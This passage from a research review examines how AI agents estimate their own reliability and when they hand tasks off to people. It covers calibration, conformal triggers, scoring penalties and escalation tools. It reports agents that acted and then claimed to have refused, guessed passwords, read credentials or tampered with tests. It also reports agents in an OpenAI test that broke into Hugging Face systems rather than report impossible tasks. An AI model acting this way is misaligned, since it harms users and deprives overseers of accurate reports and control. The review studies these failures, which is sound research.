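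Recalibrating Llama's forecasts cut their calibration error from 0.65 to less than 0.001, but only by giving nearly every step the same low probability. The recalibrated forecasts had an AUROC of 0.50, so they were no better at ranking steps by risk than a model that always reports 80%.

ALFWorld includes a planning program that can check whether each step moves away from the goal, so Lin and colleagues could locate the first mistake in each run. On average, this mistake came 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agents' average confidence in the mistaken action was 86% and 84%, so a trigger based on low confidence would probably have missed most of these mistakes. In about 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because undoing the damage had used up too many steps.

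### How early a warning comes

On research tasks, stated confidence becomes informative only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard questions by searching the web and report their confidence at every step. At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining the signals did not help.

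Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. Confidence measured before a change of direction applies to an approach the agent then drops. On BrowseComp, the benchmark with the longest searches, 87% of runs contained at least one switch to a new line of search. Agents switched less often on command-line tasks, where early actions leave lasting changes, and three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through a run.

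In the research results, confidence would be a poor early trigger for handoff. Handing off at the halfway point whenever confidence was below 90% would catch 96% of the failing runs, but only 64% of the runs handed off would be failures, barely more than the 62% among all runs. Handing off at the end of the run whenever confidence was below 80% would catch 46% of failures, and 95% of the runs handed off would be failures. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end and starting again if confidence is low. That suits an agent that only reads web pages, but an agent that changes records or deletes files may have done damage by then.

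A model's estimate of whether work is correct may be uninformative even when the work is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 coding tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC after seeing the solution | AUROC from the task alone |
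|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too optimistic and barely better than chance at spotting failures. Copies that saw only the task, before any attempt, did slightly better, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Estimates also fell as work progressed (in 97% of Claude's runs), but they fell about as much in successful runs as in failing ones.

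Telling the second copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell equally for good and bad solutions, so the prompt improved calibration but did not help distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Ordinary recalibration improved calibration far more, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30. There was weak evidence that the other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, which would make the estimates more useful for triggering handoff.

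These results differ greatly from the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the copies in this experiment could read code but not run it. In the command-line tasks, agents that could run programs and see the results had final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87. Web research may also be easier to judge at the end, because the agent can recognise an answer that fits every clue once it finds one.

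Repeating a task may give a somewhat better signal than stated confidence, but it takes much more compute. *GraphACM* (2026) measured how consistent an agent's actions were across ten runs of each task. Consistency predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for stated confidence. Li and colleagues mostly found that stated confidence in one run was a better predictor than agreement across eight runs. Neither approach is clearly better, and an agent that acts on real accounts can't repeat a task ten times.

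Probes can give earlier warnings. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small models in a crafting game and a simulated shop. After one round, the probes predicted failure at least as well as a monitor of outward behaviour did at its best, which took that monitor two or three more rounds to reach. Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to stop failing runs early, aiming to let 90% of the runs that would have succeeded continue. This cut the text the models generated by 25% to 60%. A system could hand the flagged runs to a person instead of stopping them. But the developer needs access to the model's internals and hundreds of runs with known outcomes, and larger models may behave differently.

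An early signal may show that a task is hard for the agent without showing that the current attempt is going wrong. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two by having an agent attempt each task several times. The study trained a small model to state confidence that matched the final outcome. On ALFWorld, the AUROC of that confidence over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the training method. But comparing only attempts at the same task showed no reliable improvement. The agent had learned which tasks it would fail, which helps to decide who should take a task at the start but not when to interrupt an attempt. In a second environment, a text adventure, the agent also got better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps.

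The training also cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs.

### Why step confidences do not multiply

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting 50 steps right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If errors always come together, so that a run has either 50 wrong steps or none, the chance is 99%. If no run ever has more than one error, it is 50%. Each step is right 99% of the time in all three cases, so a developer can't tell which case applies from the agent's confidence at each step, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

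In real runs, errors tend to cluster because one mistake leads to others. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no mistakes, but 62% of runs had none. Over 50 steps, the product was 14%, but 27% of runs had no mistakes.

Multiplying the agent's own confidence in each step adds a second error. If it reports 99% per step but is right 97% of the time, the product is 61%, while its actual accuracy would give 22% if errors were independent. Overconfidence makes the product too high and clustering of errors makes it too low, so a developer can't correct for one without measuring the other. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as clustering. On the long ALFWorld runs, clustering mattered much more.

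A wrong step doesn't always ruin a task, because the agent may notice and repair it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the target as uncertainty over the whole run, which should predict whether the task succeeds. It mentions taking the lowest step probability instead of multiplying the step probabilities. If every step has to be right, this gives the highest possible estimate of the run's reliability, since a run can't be more reliable than its least reliable step. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses past runs to learn how features of the whole run relate to success.

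### Conformal prediction as a trigger

Conformal prediction can set a handoff trigger with a guarantee, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Its best-known use for handoffs is KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. KnowNo asks a person for help when too many possible plans remain plausible.

The method works the same way for the request to cancel a job. A developer collects 99 past requests, finds out which job each user meant, and records the probability that the agent gave to that job. The cutoff is the tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities. For a new request, the agent lists every job with a probability at or above the cutoff. If the list contains exactly one job, the agent cancels it, and otherwise it asks. With a cutoff of 15%, the agent will act if it gives three jobs probabilities of 80%, 12% and 8%, but will ask if it gives them 55%, 40%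 and 5%.

The list is guaranteed to contain the right job at least 90% of the time if the new request is like the old ones. Such a request is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has only a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest. The guarantee still holds for a badly calibrated model, but its lists will be longer and it will ask a human more often.

Even with the guarantee, the agent can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it acts alone on 50 of the next 100 requests. All ten expected misses could be among those 50, for an error rate of 20%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method directly limits the error rate on the requests the agent handles alone.

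The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that the past and new cases were equally likely to come in any order. An agent's steps violate this assumption, just as they violate the i.i.d. assumption. Guarantees for single steps also become weaker over a whole run. If each step has up to a 2% chance of a miss, then without further assumptions, the chance of at least one miss in 50 steps could be as high as 100%.

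Later work relaxes the assumption. Some methods give more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions. Online methods adjust the cutoff after each case so that the miss rate approaches the target in the long run, but they work only if the right answer becomes known afterwards. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) combines an online method with training, adjusting the agent's behaviour and the cutoff together to reach a chosen level of reliability at low cost. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard conformal methods still don't cover runs in which every step depends on what happened before it.

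Ruan and colleagues test the whole system, which avoids having to add up error rates across steps. Two checks that each let 98% of good runs continue may together let through anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on whether they stop the same runs. So once the thresholds are final, the developer counts how many good runs in a fresh sample pass every check. Certifying with 95% confidence that at least 99% pass takes about 299 successful runs, with none stopped by the system. This test limits needless interruptions but does not measure how many failing runs get through, which matters more for preventing harm.

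### Changed conditions, rare harms and altered confidence

A trigger that works in testing can fail when conditions change, and conditions can change even within a run. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues recalibrated Qwen's forecasts using all steps together. The pooled error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence at the end of runs hardly changed. Replacing the model also changes conditions. Companies often train smaller, cheaper models to imitate larger ones, but Lin and colleagues found no paper that tested whether the smaller agent's forecasts of whole-run success stay calibrated.

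When harms are rare, a trigger with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are. The trigger in the first section's worked example has an AUROC of about 0.88, yet 97% of the actions it hands off are harmless. This problem is harder to see on benchmarks because agents fail so often on them. In the study by Li and colleagues, 95% of the end-of-run trigger's alarms were real, partly because 62% of runs failed. If one run in 500 failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were real.

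Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training models on human preferences makes their stated confidence less reliable and more inflated. If training rewards low uncertainty, an agent may learn to report less uncertainty without making fewer mistakes.

Hathidara found that training can reverse a signal. Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in recorded runs from three environments. Training on outcomes made stated confidence a much better predictor, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85. But it also made the model's word choices far more certain, and the AUROC of token entropy fell to 0.40 in one environment and 0.43 in another. In those two environments, a trigger based on entropy would have tended to hand off runs that were going well and keep those that were failing. Developers need to retest a trigger after every update to the model, including updates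 meant to make its stated confidence more accurate.

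## Experiments on models: whether a penalty makes them hand off too rarely

An agent with a good confidence signal may still fail to hand off when it should. A common explanation is that something penalizes it for handing off. "Penalty" can mean three different things here:

- A stated price is part of the instructions. A developer might write that interrupting the user costs a tenth as much as cancelling the wrong job.
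- A completion reward acts during training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so if only finished tasks earn reward, an agent that stops to ask which job the user meant earns nothing for that attempt.
- A benchmark score acts through the developer. If a test counts a question as a failure, a model that asks gets a lower score, and its developer has a reason to train it differently.

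Researchers can easily test the effect of a penalty stated in a prompt by changing one line and comparing the same model's choices. Changing a reward requires a new training run, so experiments on rewards mostly use small models. The influence of benchmarks on developers is even harder to test, and the support for it is mainly argument rather than experiment.

Whether an agent hands off "too rarely" also depends, as before, on how much an error costs compared with a review.

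### How models respond to a stated price

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases from records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. Each case included a simple rule's accuracy on similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This gave the model an estimate of its chance of being right that didn't depend on its own confidence, so the researchers could see how high that chance had to be before the model would act.

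When the prompt mentioned no costs, the implied threshold, meaning the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Judging by a straight line fitted to their choices, those last two would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, while Llama 4 Maverick's 92% makes sense if it costs about 12 times as much. If an error costs four times as much as a review, six of the eight models escalated too readily and two too reluctantly. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold.

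Overconfidence was a more common reason for models to escalate too rarely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. That estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Mixtral 8x7B had one of the most cautious thresholds, but it acted as though it were right 97% of the time, while the models' actual average accuracies were between 75% and 80%.

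They then told two models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 64% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 76% | 73% | 87% |

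Both models started with thresholds near 55%, so moving towards 75% meant escalating more often. Stating the costs had little effect on Qwen unless it also reasoned before choosing. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the cost statement alone, which contradicts the paper's summary that cost wording has no effect by itself.

Fine-tuning worked better than any prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used example responses to train Qwen to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including film recommendations, which it had not seen in training. But when the prompt left out the accuracy, which deployed agents rarely have anyone to supply, the model was right only about 84% of the time, and between 48% and 68% of the time when an error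 cost four times as much as escalating. It still did the arithmetic correctly, using a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, that tended to be just above the threshold below which it should escalate.

### Asking at a guaranteed loss

If stated penalties made models hand off too rarely, a larger penalty should make them ask much less often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such effect. Seven open-weight models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer or consult an expert. A right answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting the expert lost points through a fixed penalty and a penalty for waiting. The prompt stated the penalties and the expert's accuracy, in 54 combinations. With an expert who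 is right 80% of the time and a total penalty of 0.1 points, consulting earns 0.7 points on average, so a model should consult if its own answer is less than 70% likely to be right.

In the harshest condition, the penalty for waiting was 1.5 points. A right answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scored zero, so handing off was the worse choice however likely the model was to be right. The seven models still handed off on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

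Models often asked the expert more when waiting for a reply carried a small penalty. Given each model's measured confidence, raising the penalty from zero to 0.1 points should have lowered the asking rate by 10 to 16 percentage points. In four models, the rate instead rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. Wording may explain part of this. When consulting was free, adding that the expert would reply after zero seconds raised the asking rate in five of the seven models, by up to 23 percentage points.

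The models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but the expert's accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95% and help was free, the rate of asking should have risen by 42 to 72 points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. The models seem to have trouble combining the numbers. In a separate test without knowledge questions, all seven models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given two accuracies and a cost, they picked the better option on only 59% to 69% of trials, where always answering or always asking would score 50%.

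These results may overstate the problem for current agents. The seven models had at most 32 billion parameters and ran without reasoning, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that stating a cost worked much better with reasoning. You et al. also excluded models that almost always or almost never asked for help when it was free. They then tested 46 models, including recent commercial ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest cost, 28 clearly asked on more than 5% of questions and 16 on more than half. Many models, but not all, therefore ask for help even when it cannot be worth the cost.

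In other experiments, models made the opposite mistake and answered when they should have abstained. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 frontier models answered mathematics, medical and science questions under a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and could choose to abstain. At the highest penalty, a model should abstain unless it is more than 99% sure. One that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would average about −9 points per question. Yet the models almost never abstained at any penalty, and their expected scores quickly fell below those of a model that always abstains.

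The difference may arise because consulting an expert can still produce a right answer, while abstaining can't. In both cases the models too often chose options that might lead to an answer, and the stated numbers had little effect on this.

People appear to be more inclined to ask when a mistake would be more serious, at least when researchers ask what they would do. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask a question or act at once in everyday situations. In one situation, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was any ambiguity. They rose further, though by much less, when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

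### Taking the price out of the prompt

A developer can have ordinary software, rather than the model, compare the expected scores of answering and handing off. You et al. tested this on 2,000 trivia questions, with eight models answering and a larger model as the expert. They kept both candidate answers fixed and changed only how the system chose between them. Choosing by expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than letting the models choose.

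The rule gained just as much when it used only each model's average accuracy on earlier questions as when it used the model's confidence in each answer. The average-accuracy version makes the same choice for every question at a given penalty, whether the question is hard or easy, so its gain came entirely from asking for help when the penalty was low and not asking when it was high. A better measure of confidence might have added something. This test used the models' stated confidence, and one model gave the same value for every question.

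Putting the calculation in the prompt was less successful. A table of expected scores made three models worse at answering the questions themselves, by 6 to 36 percentage points in the original version of the experiment. An agent that has to weigh trade-offs while it works may also do the work less well.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

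They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating the value of t in the instructions. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2).

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. If one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will on average get 6 more questions right and 24 wrong.

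| Points lost for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | 70 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 70 | −140 |

The usual scoring, in the first row, ranks the model with 24 errors above the model with none. An abstention and an error each lose the point that a right answer would earn, so c_l equals c_w in the earlier formula, 1 − c_l/c_w, and the threshold is zero. A benchmark for agents scores the same way if it counts stopping to ask as failing the task. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth may give partial credit. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether an agent's code repair passes a set of tests.

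In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) apply a similar argument to agents. They define "compliance bias" as a tendency to proceed without the information, evidence or authority to act safely, and blame both training rewards and benchmarks for it.

The arithmetic shows how to maximize a score, but models may not behave that way, because a model doesn't receive its benchmark results. The scoring can affect a model only if the developer trains on similar rewards or picks the version that scores best. Stating a threshold in the instructions would not be enough, given how little the models in *Honesty over Accuracy* reacted to stated penalties, so the proposal depends on developers training for the new scores.

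### Training on right answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of such a reward. They trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, all of which had answers. A right answer earned 1 and any other reply earned 0, including "I don't know", which the prompt told the model to say if it did not know. They then tested the models on problems with missing or contradictory information. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less after training.

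They repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable problems in the same test. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although all its training problems were mathematical. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were replaced, and needed about 30% to learn to refuse.

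The two runs differed only in a tenth of the problems and what earned a reward on them, so this is good evidence that rewarding right answers suppresses refusals in small models. But refusals were already uncommon before training, when the model in the example tried to answer 70% of problems that had no answer, so the reward made an existing weakness worse.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They compared copies of the model Tülu 3 that its developers published after each stage of training. Imitating good responses and learning from people's preferences mostly raised abstention, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered it.

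Their most widely quoted result is that models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. This is weaker evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, not from a completion reward. They often gave a definite answer after reasoning that contained doubts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between seven reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts.

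Instructions can offset some of this. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. Describing those situations may work better than stating a number of points, but none of these experiments compared the two on the same model.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) comes closest to varying the penalty for abstaining during training. It describes separate training runs of one small model on mathematics problems. In every run, a right answer earned 1 and "I don't know" earned 0, but the deduction for a wrong answer varied. A larger deduction makes abstaining more favorable relative to answering. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems and was right on 70% of those it answered.

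| Points lost for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Share abstained on after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% to 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% |

At a deduction of 2.9 points, answering initially scored worse on average than abstaining, but the model's accuracy rose above the required 75% within 40 training steps, before it had learned to abstain. At 9.4 points, its accuracy never reached the 90% needed for answering to score better, and it stopped answering almost entirely. It abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

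Reward can change how often a model abstains, but here the model learned to treat nearly every problem the same way, without separating those it could solve from those it could not. If an agent hands off too rarely and its developer responds by penalizing errors more heavily, the agent might start handing off everything.

### Agents that lack information

Abstaining from a question is simpler than interrupting a task, because an agent may start work before it discovers that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*) took 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries and removed or blurred three to five necessary details in each. One task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". Agents could ask questions through a tool that simulated a person. If a question targeted a missing detail, the tool immediately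 gave the right answer. Otherwise, it replied only that the question was irrelevant.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, and what share of the missing details the agent asked about.

| Task and model | Success with all details | Success when it has to ask | Missing details asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
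| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% |

All four models were capable of doing most of the tasks but failed because they didn't get the information they needed. GPT-5.5, a later model, did better on software, with a 32% success rate, but still asked about only 55% of the missing details.

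The tasks set no penalty for asking questions, so a stated penalty can't explain these failures. Asking too few questions was not the only problem. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than the four missing details, but only 36% were relevant. The two GPT models in the table asked fewer than two questions per task in both domains. Trinh and colleagues had a model classify the failures and concluded that the GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Even with the tool available, it did this in 40% of the database failures classed as pursuing the wrong goal, but there were only 20 such failures.

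These results show that the agents asked too rarely under the benchmark's conditions, where asking carries no penalty, answers are always right, and a task is almost impossible without them. They are weak evidence of how often an agent should ask in practice, because a real person takes time to answer and is sometimes wrong.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act when they should and hold back when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead in one version and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses never gets both tasks in any pair right, and one that chooses at random does so for at most 25% of pairs. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and in 59.1%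 of those where they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

In about 18% of the runs where the agent should have refused or asked, it took no critical action but did not say that it was stopping or why, so nobody would have known to take over. In about 20% it went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refused. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they could not make the new booking the user wanted. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money.

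Agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing data and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. This fits poorly with the theory, which requires a higher threshold where an error does more harm. In 74% of the failures where a problem came up during the work, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools and carried on.

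### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained an agent, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to 1 more point in proportion to the share of missing details it had asked about. Counting only the immediate reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant.

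After training on 120 tasks, the agent asked about more of the missing details, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it solved more of the 30 test tasks in each domain. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other. So a penalty on bad questions doesn't have to suppress good ones, if the good ones are rewarded enough. Trinh and colleagues report only one set of rewards, so their experiment can't show how large a penalty would make the agent stop asking. It also doesn't show whether the agent learned when a question is worth a real person's time, because asking the simulated person took up no one's time.

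You et al. trained three small models on questions with many combinations of the penalty for asking an expert and the expert's accuracy, both stated in the prompt. On new questions with penalties in the same range, this cut the points the models lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. However, the models became less consistent. They more often made different choices under two combinations of penalty and accuracy that gave the same expected score for asking.

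For comparison, You and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the deduction for waiting fixed at a single value. It lost 51% fewer points after training, compared with 80% fewer when they trained it by their main method, which varied the deduction. But its choices hardly depended on the terms any more. When they moved the deduction from asking to answering, which makes asking the better choice more often, the model lost more points than it had before training. When the deduction for waiting was above the training range, it lost far fewer than before training. Both results are consistent with the model having learned to ask less regardless of the terms. The experiment covers one small model answering quiz questions, but it illustrates how training with a fixed deduction could make an agent reluctant to ask when the stakes change.

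### Whether completion training is to blame

The experiments on training support part of the explanation. Rewarding right answers makes small models less likely to answer "I don't know", and rewarding good questions makes an agent ask more of them. None of these experiments takes an agent that can hand off, trains it only to finish tasks, and measures whether it then hands off too rarely.

Findings about models that answer questions don't automatically apply to agents. A reward for right answers always discourages "I don't know", which ends the question without one. But when an agent asks for help, the reply can let it finish the task. In the tasks that Trinh and colleagues built, an agent almost never succeeds without asking, so a reward for finishing would favour asking. If nobody answers during training, or every task comes with full instructions, asking only uses up a step. Whether a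 reward for finishing discourages handoffs therefore depends on the training tasks, which companies seldom describe in detail.

Causes other than a penalty could make models hand off too rarely. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 on questions that leave out necessary context, the kind most like incomplete instructions to an agent. They found that its abstention dropped sharply when it was trained to imitate example responses, before any reward for right answers. They suspect that the examples contained too few incomplete questions. Overconfidence could also be a cause. An agent that overrates itself as much as the coding models in the previous section did will hand off too rarely even if it weighs the consequences perfectly.

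Comparisons between generations of models also suggest that there is no single cause. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. The Claude and Gemini results would be hard to explain if rewarding completion inevitably suppressed handoffs, unless their developers also trained for restraint.

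In a direct test, researchers would train copies of one agent on the same tasks, varying only the reward for a justified handoff. Some tasks would lack necessary information, and a person would be available to answer questions. Researchers would then count missed and needless handoffs on new tasks, using several settings for how harmful an error is relative to the burden of a review. They would also need to measure the agent's confidence before and after training. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an agent that asked less had become reluctant to hand off or had only become more confident.

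## Experiments on models: whether a way to hand off reduces harmful actions

A developer who can't retrain an agent can still change what it can do when it gets stuck. One option is to add an escalation channel, a tool the agent can use to report a problem to a person instead of carrying on. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 give agents tasks they can't properly finish, offer some of the agents this channel, and count how often they do something harmful or dishonest.

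*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which agents met tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gomez, OpenAI's post-mortem lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. OpenAI proposes graders that reward agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

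An exit might not have been enough in that case. The agents continued for days after they had the right answer, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got it. Gomez argues that a report stating this belief would have let a person correct it.

### Agents that face a barrier

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a set of 102 software repairs with faults added to the agent's working environment. In one version, the agent has to fix a bug in a folder that only an administrator can change. Six of the twelve kinds of fault are lasting barriers like this that the agent can't remove without help. Two others clear up by themselves, so an agent that escalates at the first error will do badly on those.

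For each lasting barrier, the researchers wrote rules for when an agent has seen enough to know that it needs help. For the locked folder, an agent has seen enough once it has had an edit refused and has either seen who owns the folder or failed to change the folder's permissions. On average, agents reached this point after 7.5 of the 80 steps they were allowed. Under the theory of optimal stopping, an agent has reason to continue while further steps bring useful evidence, but these agents had little left to learn after this point.

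Chen and colleagues tested eight models with and without an escalation tool in 19,371 runs. Using the tool ended the run and filed a ticket. Agents without the tool could still stop honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified. When these agents faced a lasting barrier, they gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs but still used up their whole budget in 33.5%.

The tool's effect is clearest in the 4,271 pairs of runs where the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without it. The tool cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of actions after the agent had enough evidence from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Unsafe requests included attempts to guess passwords, read protected credentials or tamper with tests, and counted even if the system refused them.

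Shorter runs explain part of that last drop. Runs with an unsafe request fell by a factor of 5.7, while actions after the evidence point fell by a factor of 2.2, so unsafe requests fell by a factor of about 2.6 relative to the number of actions. Even this may overstate how much the agents' choices changed, because some agents try unsafe actions only late in a run. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash started guessing credentials at step 69.

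The models differed widely. The table covers all runs with lasting barriers.

| Model | Hit the run limit, without → with tool | Unsafe request, without → with tool | Filed a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 0.6% | 4.2% → 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% → 12% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 26% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 69% |
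| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 14% | 3.3% → 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues argue that persistence drives unsafe behaviour, noting that every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence. But an agent has little reason to guess a password before it meets a barrier. The comparison between models doesn't support a simple link either, since Haiku persisted the most but rarely made unsafe requests, while Sol never hit the limit but made them in 4.1% of runs. They also blame training that rewards finishing tasks, but their experiment did not vary the training.

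### Handing off too early or not at all

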